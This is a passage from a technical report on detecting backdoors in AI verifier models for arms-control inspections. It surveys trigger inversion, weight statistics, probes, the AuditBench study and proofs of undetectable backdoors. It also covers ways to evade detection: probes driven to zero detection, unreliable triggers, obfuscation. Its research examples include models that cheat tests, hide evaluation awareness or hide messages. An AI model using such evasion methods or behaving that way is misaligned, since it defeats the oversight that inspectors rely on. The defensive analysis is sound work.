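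A partial repair could be more useful to an inspector than to a company. If a trigger works 66% of the time and fails at random, a host that needs it to work on ten separate logs has less than a 2% chance of getting all ten through. But the 66% could be an average that includes some models in which the trigger always works. A host that can test logs on the repaired weights could also submit only the ones that pass.

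### Backdoors that further training cannot change

Some backdoors survive any amount of further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a builder can quickly convert any neural network into one that gives the same output for every input but does not change under gradient descent. The new network has one extra layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

The method relies on redundancy. The builder arranges the network so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the error, so every adjustment is zero and the weights stay the same, whatever examples the inspector chooses.

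An inspector would notice a verifier that learned nothing from any example, and could refuse it for that reason. A builder might avoid this by protecting only the part of the network that contains the backdoor and letting the rest learn normally. Backdoors based on digital signatures, which querying can't detect, usually resist retraining in this way already. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their other kind of backdoor, which even someone who reads the weights can't detect, can be made to do the same.

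Ordinary planted backdoors can also survive retraining. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others in which behaviour tied to a trigger remained after training meant to make the model safe.

### Which copy the parties use

Retraining produces a different model with a different fingerprint. If the inspector retrains a copy only as a test, the two states can wipe that copy afterward and use the original, to which all their other inspections still apply. But the original still contains any backdoor that the retraining removed from the copy.

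If the host and inspector want retraining to remove hidden behaviour, they have to use the retrained model. But an inspector who chose the training examples could have used them to plant a leak, and a host that helped to choose them could have planted a trigger. Retraining can also damage skills that the examples didn't cover. Both sides would therefore have to start their inspections again.

The states could limit this work by retraining first and inspecting afterward. They would agree on a short list of examples, with each side supplying half and reading all of them. A list of fifty logs would be short enough to read closely. In Lamerton and Roger's small model, it took about 900 examples to train a backdoor that worked every time, though a skilled attacker may need fewer.

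Each side would also want proof that the new weights came from the agreed examples. Both could repeat the training and compare fingerprints of the weights, but these may differ even if neither side cheated. Soopal and colleagues got identical weights when they repeated a training run on the same machine, but different weights on another machine. The states should therefore do the retraining once, on site, on a machine that both sides watch, and repeat it there if either asks.

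If retraining a disposable copy produces a large, unexplained improvement, it would be safer for the inspector to ask for a new verifier than to adopt the improved copy. One hidden condition makes others more likely, and the training examples may have corrected only the one the inspector found.

### Retraining as a test for leakage

Much less is known about whether retraining could help the host. The UK game, the marker experiments and the TrojAI repair contests measured hidden ability, planted behaviour or general skill. None of them tested whether fine-tuning reveals that a model passes on secrets.

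The method doesn't transfer easily. The inspector can train a copy toward the right verdict, but the host doesn't know what code a leaking verifier would use, so it has no examples to train toward. The host could invent a code, such as answering "not compliant" whenever a log mentions a certain method, and train a copy to use it. But any capable model could probably learn this, so success wouldn't indicate whether the original leaks.

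The host could instead train the verifier to give the same output for pairs of logs that differ only in a secret. That might reduce accidental leaks, but for the same reason as with rubber-stamping, it would probably miss a leak that needs a trigger. It could also backfire, as training against hostile questions did with one of Duddu and He's models.

Retraining may have a narrower use if the builder trained the verifier on real logs. The host could fine-tune a copy to continue passages from some logs of that kind, then check whether it reproduces secrets from others. This would test what the weights contain rather than what the verdicts reveal, so it would matter mainly before an inspector takes a copy home. Finding no secrets would be weak evidence that the weights contain none, because a better-designed attempt might still recover some.

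## Reading the weights and internal activity

A party that holds the verifier's weights can look for a backdoor without first guessing the trigger. It can compare the weights with those of other models, use the verifier's weights to work out which inputs would flip the verdict, or read the numbers the verifier computes while processing a log.

TrojAI, the US programme that ran the repair contests, spent most of its effort on detection. Research teams wrote programs that examined a model and estimated how likely it was to contain a backdoor. NIST ran these programs on models withheld from the teams, using machines with no network connection, so that no one could study a model by hand. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few small layers, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

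Only 194 of them, or 1%, were large language models. The others were built for narrower tasks, such as classifying images, flagging malware or moving through simple game worlds. The evidence is therefore much stronger for small, specialised models than for the kind of model a state would use as a verifier.

### Statistics on the weights

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Planting a backdoor changes some of these numbers, and the changes may show up in summary statistics, such as each matrix's largest value, its average and how widely its values vary. One kind of detector calculates these statistics and passes them to an ordinary classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored. The detector doesn't run the suspect model, so it needs no test logs.

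Other statistics describe a matrix as a whole. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. A planted rule might add one strong direction, which would lower the stable rank, defined as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For example, four singular values of 3 give a stable rank of 36/9, or 4. If one of them rises to 10, the stable rank falls to 127/100, or about 1.3.

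The detector also has to ignore the order of the neurons, the small units that make up each layer. A builder can shuffle them along with their connections, which moves the numbers in the model's matrices but doesn't change its behavior. Shuffling doesn't affect singular values, so the detector can still use them. It can also sort the weights before comparing them.

TrojAI rated detectors by the chance that they give a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. One detector based on weight statistics got 0.99 in two rounds with malware classifiers and one with game-playing agents. It got 0.95 on language-processing models and in a second game-playing round, but 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 in a third malware round. In most rounds, checking all the models took between 9 and 50 minutes. The object-locating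 models took 34 hours because the detector calculated many more statistics for them.

Even a score of 0.95 is less reassuring than it seems. The table is based on the assumptions that the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, that the inspector accepts false alarms on 10% of clean models, and that the inspector initially thinks a backdoor is as likely as not.

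| Detector's score | Backdoored models it catches | Chance that a model it passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 41% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 50% |

These figures hold only if the host's backdoor resembles the ones the detector was trained on. In TrojAI it usually did, because the models for training detectors and the hidden models for testing them came from the same dataset in each round. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked in one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another.

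Weight statistics also become less useful for detecting backdoors as models grow, because a builder can spread tiny changes over many weights instead of making the large changes to individual weights that a small model requires. Spare capacity also makes detection harder, because a backdoor can use weights that the main task doesn't need. Reading training logs is a hard task, but a model that can also write poetry and translate Korean has a lot of capacity that it doesn't need for logs.

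If the two states build the verifier from a published model, the inspector can subtract the published weights and study only the difference. When TrojAI's organisers planted backdoors in models that were already trained, the weights changed very little, which made detection easier in some ways. But changes from ordinary training can mask a backdoor, and one that was already in the published model won't show up in the difference. Comparing the two models' answers has the same limits.

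Labelled practice models are harder to get. In an early TrojAI round, teams had 1,656 models to practise on, each trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. In the two detection rounds with large language models, they had 12 and 11. An inspector could make its own collection by retraining the published model several hundred times and planting a backdoor in half of the copies. A state could afford this, but its engineers would have to guess what kind of backdoor the host might plant.

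### Searching backwards for a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the planted behaviour and works back to an input that causes it. The inspector takes some logs with violations that the verifier correctly flags, then searches for a short string that makes it approve all of them. If *t* is a candidate string and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the logs, the search tries to make this number as small as possible:

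*L*(*t*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *P*("compliant" | *x*ᵢ with *t* added)

*P* is the probability the verifier assigns to the answer "compliant". If *P* is 1% on every log, *L* is about 4.6. A string that raised *P* to 99% on every log would lower *L* to about 0.01.

With the weights, the inspector can calculate which small changes to the input would reduce *L* most, make those changes, and repeat. This works well for images, because a program can make a pixel slightly darker. Text has no such small steps, so the program has to swap one token for another and run the model again to see whether *L* fell.

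A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different strings of five tokens, far too many to try, so a search can succeed only with some indication that it is getting closer to the trigger. If part of the trigger produces part of the effect, the program can assemble the trigger piece by piece, but it has no such guidance if only the complete string has any effect.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially in the later rounds with larger models. It also takes much more computing than weight statistics. Trying each of 100,000 strings on ten logs of 100,000 tokens would take 116 days on a machine that processes 10,000 tokens per second. Cutting each log to a 1,000-token extract would reduce this to 28 hours, but the search could then miss a trigger that works only in a full log.

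The inspector also needs to know what a normal result looks like. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and compares their sizes. If one is much smaller than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. A verifier has only two verdicts, too few for a useful comparison, so the inspector would have to run the same search on clean verifiers to learn how short a string can normally flip the verdict.

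The search will fail if the inspector is wrong about the trigger's form. Some of TrojAI's image backdoors worked only when a coloured shape was in a certain part of the picture. Others responded to a colour filter over the whole picture, which a search for a small patch is poorly suited to find. For text, the organisers used only words and short phrases as triggers, not features of a whole document. A treaty backdoor could respond to four-space indentation throughout a log, and the contests don't show how well trigger inversion would find it.

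A model's output sometimes reveals its trigger. One of TrojAI's early language-model triggers was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in training that, given the word "mercury", the model always produced the other two. The planted responses were just as easy to spot, so the organisers switched to subtler ones. In one, the model answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product.

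A backdoor that doesn't always work is harder to find. In one language-model round, four detectors that had scored perfectly did far worse on less reliable backdoors, and at worst did about as well as guessing. A host with its own copy of the verifier might choose such a backdoor, since it can test doctored logs in private and submit only those that pass.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or something in the context. They judge traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for these models. This is consistent with the success of trigger inversion in the contests, where the triggers were fixed words and phrases and the models had at most 9 billion weights.

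### False alarms from natural flaws

A model can acquire a flaw much like a backdoor without anyone planting it. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to recognise cows by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans". Similarly, if every training log that contains the word "evaluation" records a compliant run, a verifier might learn to approve any log containing that word.

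Trigger inversion would find this word just as it would find a planted one. It would also find adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model that no one has tampered with. A model that often misjudges one kind of input can also look as though it has a backdoor for that kind. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The organisers tried to reduce them by making their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but the teams still had to add filters to their detectors.

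The two states would have less control over how many natural flaws their verifier has. An inspector who finds a string that flips the verdict can check whether it also flips the verdicts of clean verifiers built in the same way. If it does, the flaw is probably natural. If it affects only the host's model, the inspector has more reason to suspect that the host planted the flaw, but the host could still plausibly deny it because training the same model twice can produce different flaws.

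A host that learns that the word "evaluation" gets a log approved can use it as easily as a trigger it planted, so the inspector should insist on a repair in either case and avoid accusing the host of cheating. But the inspector can't demand a verifier with no such flaws, because no one knows how to build one. The states could agree on a limit, such as that no string shorter than ten tokens may flip the verifier's verdict on more than half of a set of test logs. They could also have a simple program replace file names, comments and job numbers with neutral labels before the verifier reads a log, which would leave the host fewer places to put a trigger.

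### Reading internal activity

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers that each compute 8,192 numbers per token. A log of 100,000 tokens would therefore produce about 66 billion numbers, and an inspector needs a tool to find anything meaningful in them.

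A linear probe is a formula that estimates from the verifier's internal activity whether some concept is present. It multiplies each number in a list of activity values by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. To set the coefficients, the inspector runs the verifier on labelled examples, such as 1,000 logs with a violation and 1,000 without, and finds the coefficients that best separate the two groups. This takes little more computing than running the verifier on the logs.

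A probe could help catch a verifier that detects a violation but doesn't report it. If the probe indicates a violation and the verdict is "compliant", something may be wrong. Like Liu and Zou's check on explanations, this check needs a log that contains the trigger, so it is most useful during real inspections. It would miss a backdoor that acts early enough to stop the model from detecting the violation.

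Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that such probes detect concepts, not intentions. Henry also cites an experiment in which Bailey and others reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and a host that built the verifier had that control. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in an older language model that seemed to represent a single concept, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. A probe that works on invented logs might fail on real ones for the same reason.

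The inspector can also change the activity and see what happens, a technique called steering. In a test that Henry describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the activity patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of these changes, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. An inspector could use steering to check whether a verifier is stricter when a log looks invented. But making a test log seem real to the verifier won't trigger a backdoor that depends on a file name.

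A **sparse autoencoder** breaks activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it to rebuild each list of numbers from as few features as possible, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Unlike a probe, it can find concepts no one thought to look for. But training one takes a great deal of text and computing, and each model needs its own. If the states build the verifier from a published model, they may be able to use an autoencoder already trained on that model, but it may have no feature for something the builder added later.

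Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid this training by examining individual neurons. They compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The method needs a clean original model but no labelled examples, though neurons generally detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on such examples.

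Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activity numbers into a description, and the other learns to turn the description back into numbers. Both copies score higher when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals. A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers harder to rebuild, so the descriptions become more informative as training continues.

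Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In an automated auditing test, AI agents with access to the method did better than agents without it. But training rewards a description for allowing the second copy to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true. A treaty inspector should also be cautious because both copies start with the suspect model's weights and would inherit any backdoor in them.

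| Tool | What it needs besides the weights | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Labelled clean and backdoored models; a clean reference model helps | Minutes to hours for a set of small models |
| Trigger inversion | Logs with known violations, clean verifiers for comparison | Hours to months on one machine |
| Linear probe | Labelled logs | Little more than running the verifier |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of text | A long training run for each model |
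| Descriptions in words | Permission to train two copies of the verifier | Training two models as large as the verifier |

### Why deeper access did not help more

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) compared tools that read a model's internals with simple questioning. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, then investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run, the agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens and make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

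With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internal activity. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, had the suspect model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the opening words of the suspect model's answers.

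The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from sample conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess by having them imitate answers with the confessions removed, and also penalised some models for the original confessions. The table shows the average effect of giving the agent one of the five internal tools in addition to chat.

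| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with penalties, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points. A treaty inspector should expect at least this much difficulty, because a host hiding a backdoor would train the verifier against every tool it knew of.

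Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why useful tools did not lead to more correct guesses. The agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering the model toward honesty made the model report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

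The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a guess. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On the versions that were easiest to audit, it identified this behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. With the best query-based tools, it identified the behaviour in 15.

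One of the 14 behaviours was close to a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped find it. Sparse autoencoders and two other tools recorded activity while the model answered 50 general questions, which probably didn't trigger the behaviour. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation worked much better. It invented users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of testing how it treated them. In the versions trained only to imitate, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

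An inspector could try the same method by having the verifier write training logs and looking for odd strings that recur. The method worked even on the half of the AuditBench models that researchers had trained only on the model's own replies, never on the user's words. But "someone from Anthropic" is a much easier condition to reproduce than a random 64-bit string.

AuditBench may underestimate what a good inspector could do with internal tools. A human expert or a stronger AI agent would probably use them better than Haiku 4.5 did, and AuditBench predates the descriptions in words that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. The inspector also has a narrower question, since it already suspects that the verifier approves violations and only needs to find the condition under which it does so. However, Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because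 they planted each behaviour with short, narrow training.

Developers of these tools are cautious about them too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to safety work that can have an effect within 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, but the team is having more success translating internal activity into words. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

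Lindsey also gives a reason to keep developing tools for reading a model's internals. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If verifiers improve in the same way, their written explanations will become less useful to an inspector.

### What each side would look for

The inspector looks for anything that turns "not compliant" into "compliant". It would run trigger inversion on logs with known violations, compare the verifier's weights and neurons with those of the model it came from, and probe for violations that the verifier detects internally but doesn't report. With the weights, the inspector can also see the probability behind each verdict. An unusual file name that lowers the probability of "not compliant" from 99.9% to 60% is worth investigating, even though the verdict stays the same.

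The host has a harder time defining what to look for. An honest verifier has to read the host's secrets to do its job, so finding them in its internal activity with a probe doesn't show that anything is wrong. The host needs to know whether the secrets affect the output. To test this, it can run the verifier on its paired test logs, which differ only in one planted secret, and copy the activity at the secret's position from one run into the other. If this changes the probability of "compliant", the secret affects the output, even if the verdict stays the same.

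Some influence of this kind is normal, because an unfamiliar training method could make an honest verifier slightly less certain, so the host would have to compare the effect with that of harmless changes, such as a different username. The host could also run trigger inversion in the opposite direction, looking for strings that make the verifier label a compliant log "not compliant". If these strings tended to be the names of the host's methods, a builder might have planted them as signals. But a code that depended on a combination of details spread across the log would be very hard to find this way.

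Researchers have measured much less about how well this search finds leaks than about how well it finds rubber-stamping. The closest thing to a leak in AuditBench is a model that hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be writing training data for other models. The host depends less on this search than the inspector does, because the host can limit how much information any leak carries.

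The host may also want to know whether the weights contain secrets, for example if it trained the verifier on real logs and then tried to make the verifier forget them. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had gone through several such "unlearning" methods, which were meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a host should not let an inspector take home a model if unlearning is the only protection for its secrets.

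For both host and inspector, finding nothing is weak evidence that the verifier has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a method finds 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best AuditBench tool did, and never raises a false alarm. If the chance of a hidden behaviour was 50% before the test, a clean result still leaves a 30% chance. At a detection rate of 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the remaining chance is 44%. The real chances would be higher, because every tool raises some false alarms. AuditBench doesn't measure how common false alarms are, since all 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour.

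Combining several tools helps if each one catches backdoors that the others miss, but it doesn't guarantee detection. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team failed in the first phase even though it had both questioning and measurements of internal activity.

A positive result is far more useful. If the inspector finds a string that makes the verifier approve violations, it can add the string to a test log and show the host how the verdict changes. The host can repeat the test on its own copy, so it doesn't have to trust the inspector's tools.

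## What weight inspection provably cannot find

Some backdoors would escape every practical tool for reading weights, including tools not yet invented. Cryptographers have proved this for certain kinds of model, but not for the large language models that states would most likely use as verifiers. The proofs still help an inspector by showing which designs it should refuse.

### Two meanings of "undetectable"

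Suppose the host secretly tosses a coin, then trains the verifier honestly if it lands heads or plants a backdoor if it lands tails. The host gives the inspector every weight and asks whether the verifier has a backdoor. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. As with querying, efficient tests include practically any test an inspector could run. With unlimited time, the inspector might still find the answer, just as someone could break a cipher by trying every key.

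Goldwasser and colleagues define this property relative to a particular honest training method. The tampered model must look like one the method would have produced, so each theorem applies only to a specific kind of model.

Statistical undetectability is a stronger property, because it limits every test, however much computing power the inspector has. A single toss can't reveal whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Training also involves chance, because it starts from random numbers. If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, honest training would produce almost the same models, with almost the same probabilities, as training that plants the backdoor. An inspector who receives one verifier is like someone who sees one toss, and can't reliably tell which kind of training produced it.

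Mathematicians measure the difference by the total variation distance:

*d* = the largest value, over all possible tests, of *P*(test flags a tampered model) − *P*(test flags an honest model)

If *d* is 0.01, a test that flags 10% of honest models can flag at most 11% of tampered ones. In the coin-toss game, the inspector's best guess would be right 50.5% of the time. The finished weights contain almost no evidence of tampering, so the inspector would have to find out how the host chose its random numbers.

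### Simple networks with rigged random numbers

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of network. Each has a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output layer's weights. One kind applies a cosine to random mixtures of the input, and the other applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The dishonest maker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and changes only how it picks the random numbers. A small secret change to any input then reverses the cosine network's answer. Even if the maker hands over the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can tell the tampered network from an honest one.

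This defeats the weight statistics and singular values that worked well in many TrojAI rounds. A proof that the maker ran the agreed program on the agreed data doesn't help either, unless it also covers the random numbers. That is a reason for the two states to generate those numbers jointly.

The result depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. For the cosine network, the assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a very short step between two points of a lattice seems infeasible in hundreds of dimensions. For the ReLU network, the assumption is that planted clique is hard. In this problem, someone secretly makes one group in a large random network of acquaintances all know each other, and a computer has to find the group.

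*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the cosine version with ordinary numerical software. Its statistical tests found no difference between tampered and clean models.

These backdoors are triggered by the same secret change to every input, so an inspector who obtained one doctored input and its original could subtract one from the other and learn the key. The host would need to keep its original logs from the inspector, and the logs' confidentiality would help it do so. Signature-based backdoors, which querying can't detect, don't have this weakness.

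The cosine backdoor also gives its maker less of an advantage than it seems to. According to later work by Bogdanov and others, anyone with the weights can efficiently find changes that fool the cosine network at least as well as the backdoor does. This hardly helps an inspector, since it means a host with a copy of the weights could fool even an honest network of this kind.

### Deep networks that confuse two inputs

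Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with many layers, and proved the stronger, statistical form of undetectability. Their networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* numbers in the input by a fixed table of random numbers and produces a much shorter list of *m* numbers. Training never changes this table.
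- The later layers can't greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

This backdoor lets its maker change any input substantially, by adding a secret pattern to it, with almost no effect on the network's output. Most research on fooling models studies the reverse case, in which a small change to the input has a large effect on the output.

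For a treaty verifier, the danger is that one of the two inputs describes a violation and the other a compliant run. The verifier will almost certainly give the violating record the same verdict as the compliant one. The host doesn't have to corrupt the rule that separates "compliant" from "not compliant", because the difference between the two records disappears before the rule applies.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a test's chance of flagging a tampered network can exceed its chance of flagging an honest one by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose a network reads a million power measurements from a data centre and its first layer reduces them to 100 numbers. Then *m* = 100, *n* = 1,000,000 and √(*m*/*n*) = 0.01, or one percentage point. A test that flags 10% of honest networks would therefore flag at most about 11% of tampered ones. Including the logarithmic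 factor would raise the limit to about three points, and the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The limit is nearly exact, because a simple test gains an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*) by checking whether the squares of the first layer's weights add up to slightly less than expected. An inspector could increase this small advantage only by testing thousands of independently trained verifiers from the same maker, and a treaty would supply one or a few.

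An inspector with unlimited computing time could find two inputs that the network confuses, but this would not show that the network is dishonest, because honest networks of this kind almost certainly contain such pairs too. The maker knows where to find such a pair, and if standard assumptions about lattices hold, no one else can find a comparable one efficiently.

In a small trial on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted pattern changed the output hundreds of millions of times less than the best pattern that three search methods found. However, the backdoor was too strong for the theorem to guarantee that it was statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss such a backdoor, but they have not proved it.

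They also built a working example with Fashion-MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using their network's output identified the type of clothing correctly about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for purely linear models. The network treated a picture of an ankle boot and its visibly altered version as more alike than two ordinary pictures of boots. The example therefore shows that the network is useful and that the backdoor works. It does not show how well the backdoor is hidden, because the first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(*m*/*n*) about 0.57, and the theorem guarantees very little at that size.

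### How far the proofs reach a real verifier

The maker also can't pair any violation it likes with any compliant record, because the two inputs always differ by the secret pattern or a multiple of it. The pattern is random and raises about half of the numbers while lowering the rest. If it moved each of a million power measurements up or down by one unit, the total would typically change by only about a thousand units, so a host could hardly hide a large increase in electricity use this way. The theorem guarantees that confusing pairs exist, but the host would still have to find one in which one input is compliant and the other shows a violation.

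Text is even less suitable. Adding one to some of a log's character codes and subtracting one from the rest would turn the log into gibberish, and a simple format check would reject it before it reached the verifier.

The conditions on the network also exclude most verifiers. An ordinary language model starts by looking up a long list of numbers for each token, and it learns these lists during training, so it lacks the required frozen random layer that shrinks the input. A model that gives one of two verdicts also doesn't fully meet the condition on later layers, because it reduces its whole input to a single choice. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues built a network that produces a list of numbers instead of a classification.

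The proof needs that last condition only to establish that outsiders can't find confusing pairs. If a builder added a final step that turned the network's output into a verdict, the two members of each of the maker's pairs would still usually get the same verdict, and the first layer would be just as hard to tell from an honest one. An inspector should therefore not accept a design merely because its last layer breaks the conditions.

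*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result. Its method works with any procedure for training a neural network, provided that the builder then obfuscates the model, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its inner workings are unintelligible. The method requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a demanding form under which no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally large programs that do the same thing. The paper extends the result to language models by adding an assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text.

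This result is the closest in scope to a real verifier but the least practical. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem is also about distinguishing a tampered obfuscated model from an honest obfuscated one. If the agreement requires unobfuscated weights, the obfuscation itself would expose the builder.

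A builder might still ask to obfuscate a verifier to protect its design and training data, which is a legitimate interest. The inspector should refuse, as it would refuse a sealed component under the Los Alamos rule against black boxes. It should also refuse a frozen random layer unless both sides chose the random numbers. A verifier built from a published language model needs neither feature, so an honest builder would lose little if the inspector refused them.

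No one has proved that an ordinary trained language model can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor, or that inspectors can always find a backdoor if there is one. The theory is moving closer to models in practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Choudhary and others on already trained image classifiers, which relies on a problem related to planted clique. For language models, the inspector has only experimental evidence, and auditors in those experiments often miss hidden behaviour that is much easier to find than such a backdoor would be.

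### Whether the 2026 advances weaken the assumptions

AI systems made rapid progress on cryptography and complexity theory in 2026, so the assumptions behind these theorems need rechecking. The most relevant result is a new quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The difficulty of breaking these lattices grows much more slowly with their size than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in current US standards, however, the new attack needs far more computation than older ones.

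The backdoor theorems rely on unstructured lattices, which have no such pattern. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use them, with either ordinary or quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers Anthropic's other findings meaningful evidence that these systems are secure.

*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers a direct threat from that summer, a proposed method for solving the underlying problems efficiently on a quantum computer. In August, three researchers proved that the algorithm can't work, however Simon's analysis is repaired.

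OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve, also does not undermine the backdoor theorems, which assume directly that lattice problems have no efficient solution. Some other results about lattices, such as those in *Mind the Gap?*, assumed the hypothesis and have lost their support. The refutation has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, but these are still far from efficient.

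In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They have not published their methods, so outsiders can't yet work out exactly which assumptions have failed.

We have less evidence about planted clique. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has planted clique in its title. This is weak evidence that the problem is still hard, since a paper may have implications that its title doesn't mention.

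| Claim | What it assumes | Effect of the 2026 advances |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient test detects the backdoor in the cosine network | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | None known |
| No efficient test detects the backdoor in the ReLU network | Planted clique is hard | None known |
| No test gains more than about √(*m*/*n*) against the deep networks | Nothing unproved | None possible |
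| Only the maker of such a deep network can find inputs it confuses so closely | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | None known |
| A backdoor can hide in any obfuscated network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the best-supported ways of building this obfuscation depend partly on older cryptography, which quantum computers could break. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may or may not extend to it.

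If someone found an efficient way to solve problems on unstructured lattices, inspectors could detect the backdoor in the cosine network, but the deep networks would become more dangerous. Their backdoors would remain statistically undetectable, and any host with the weights could search for confusing pairs, even in a network no one had tampered with.

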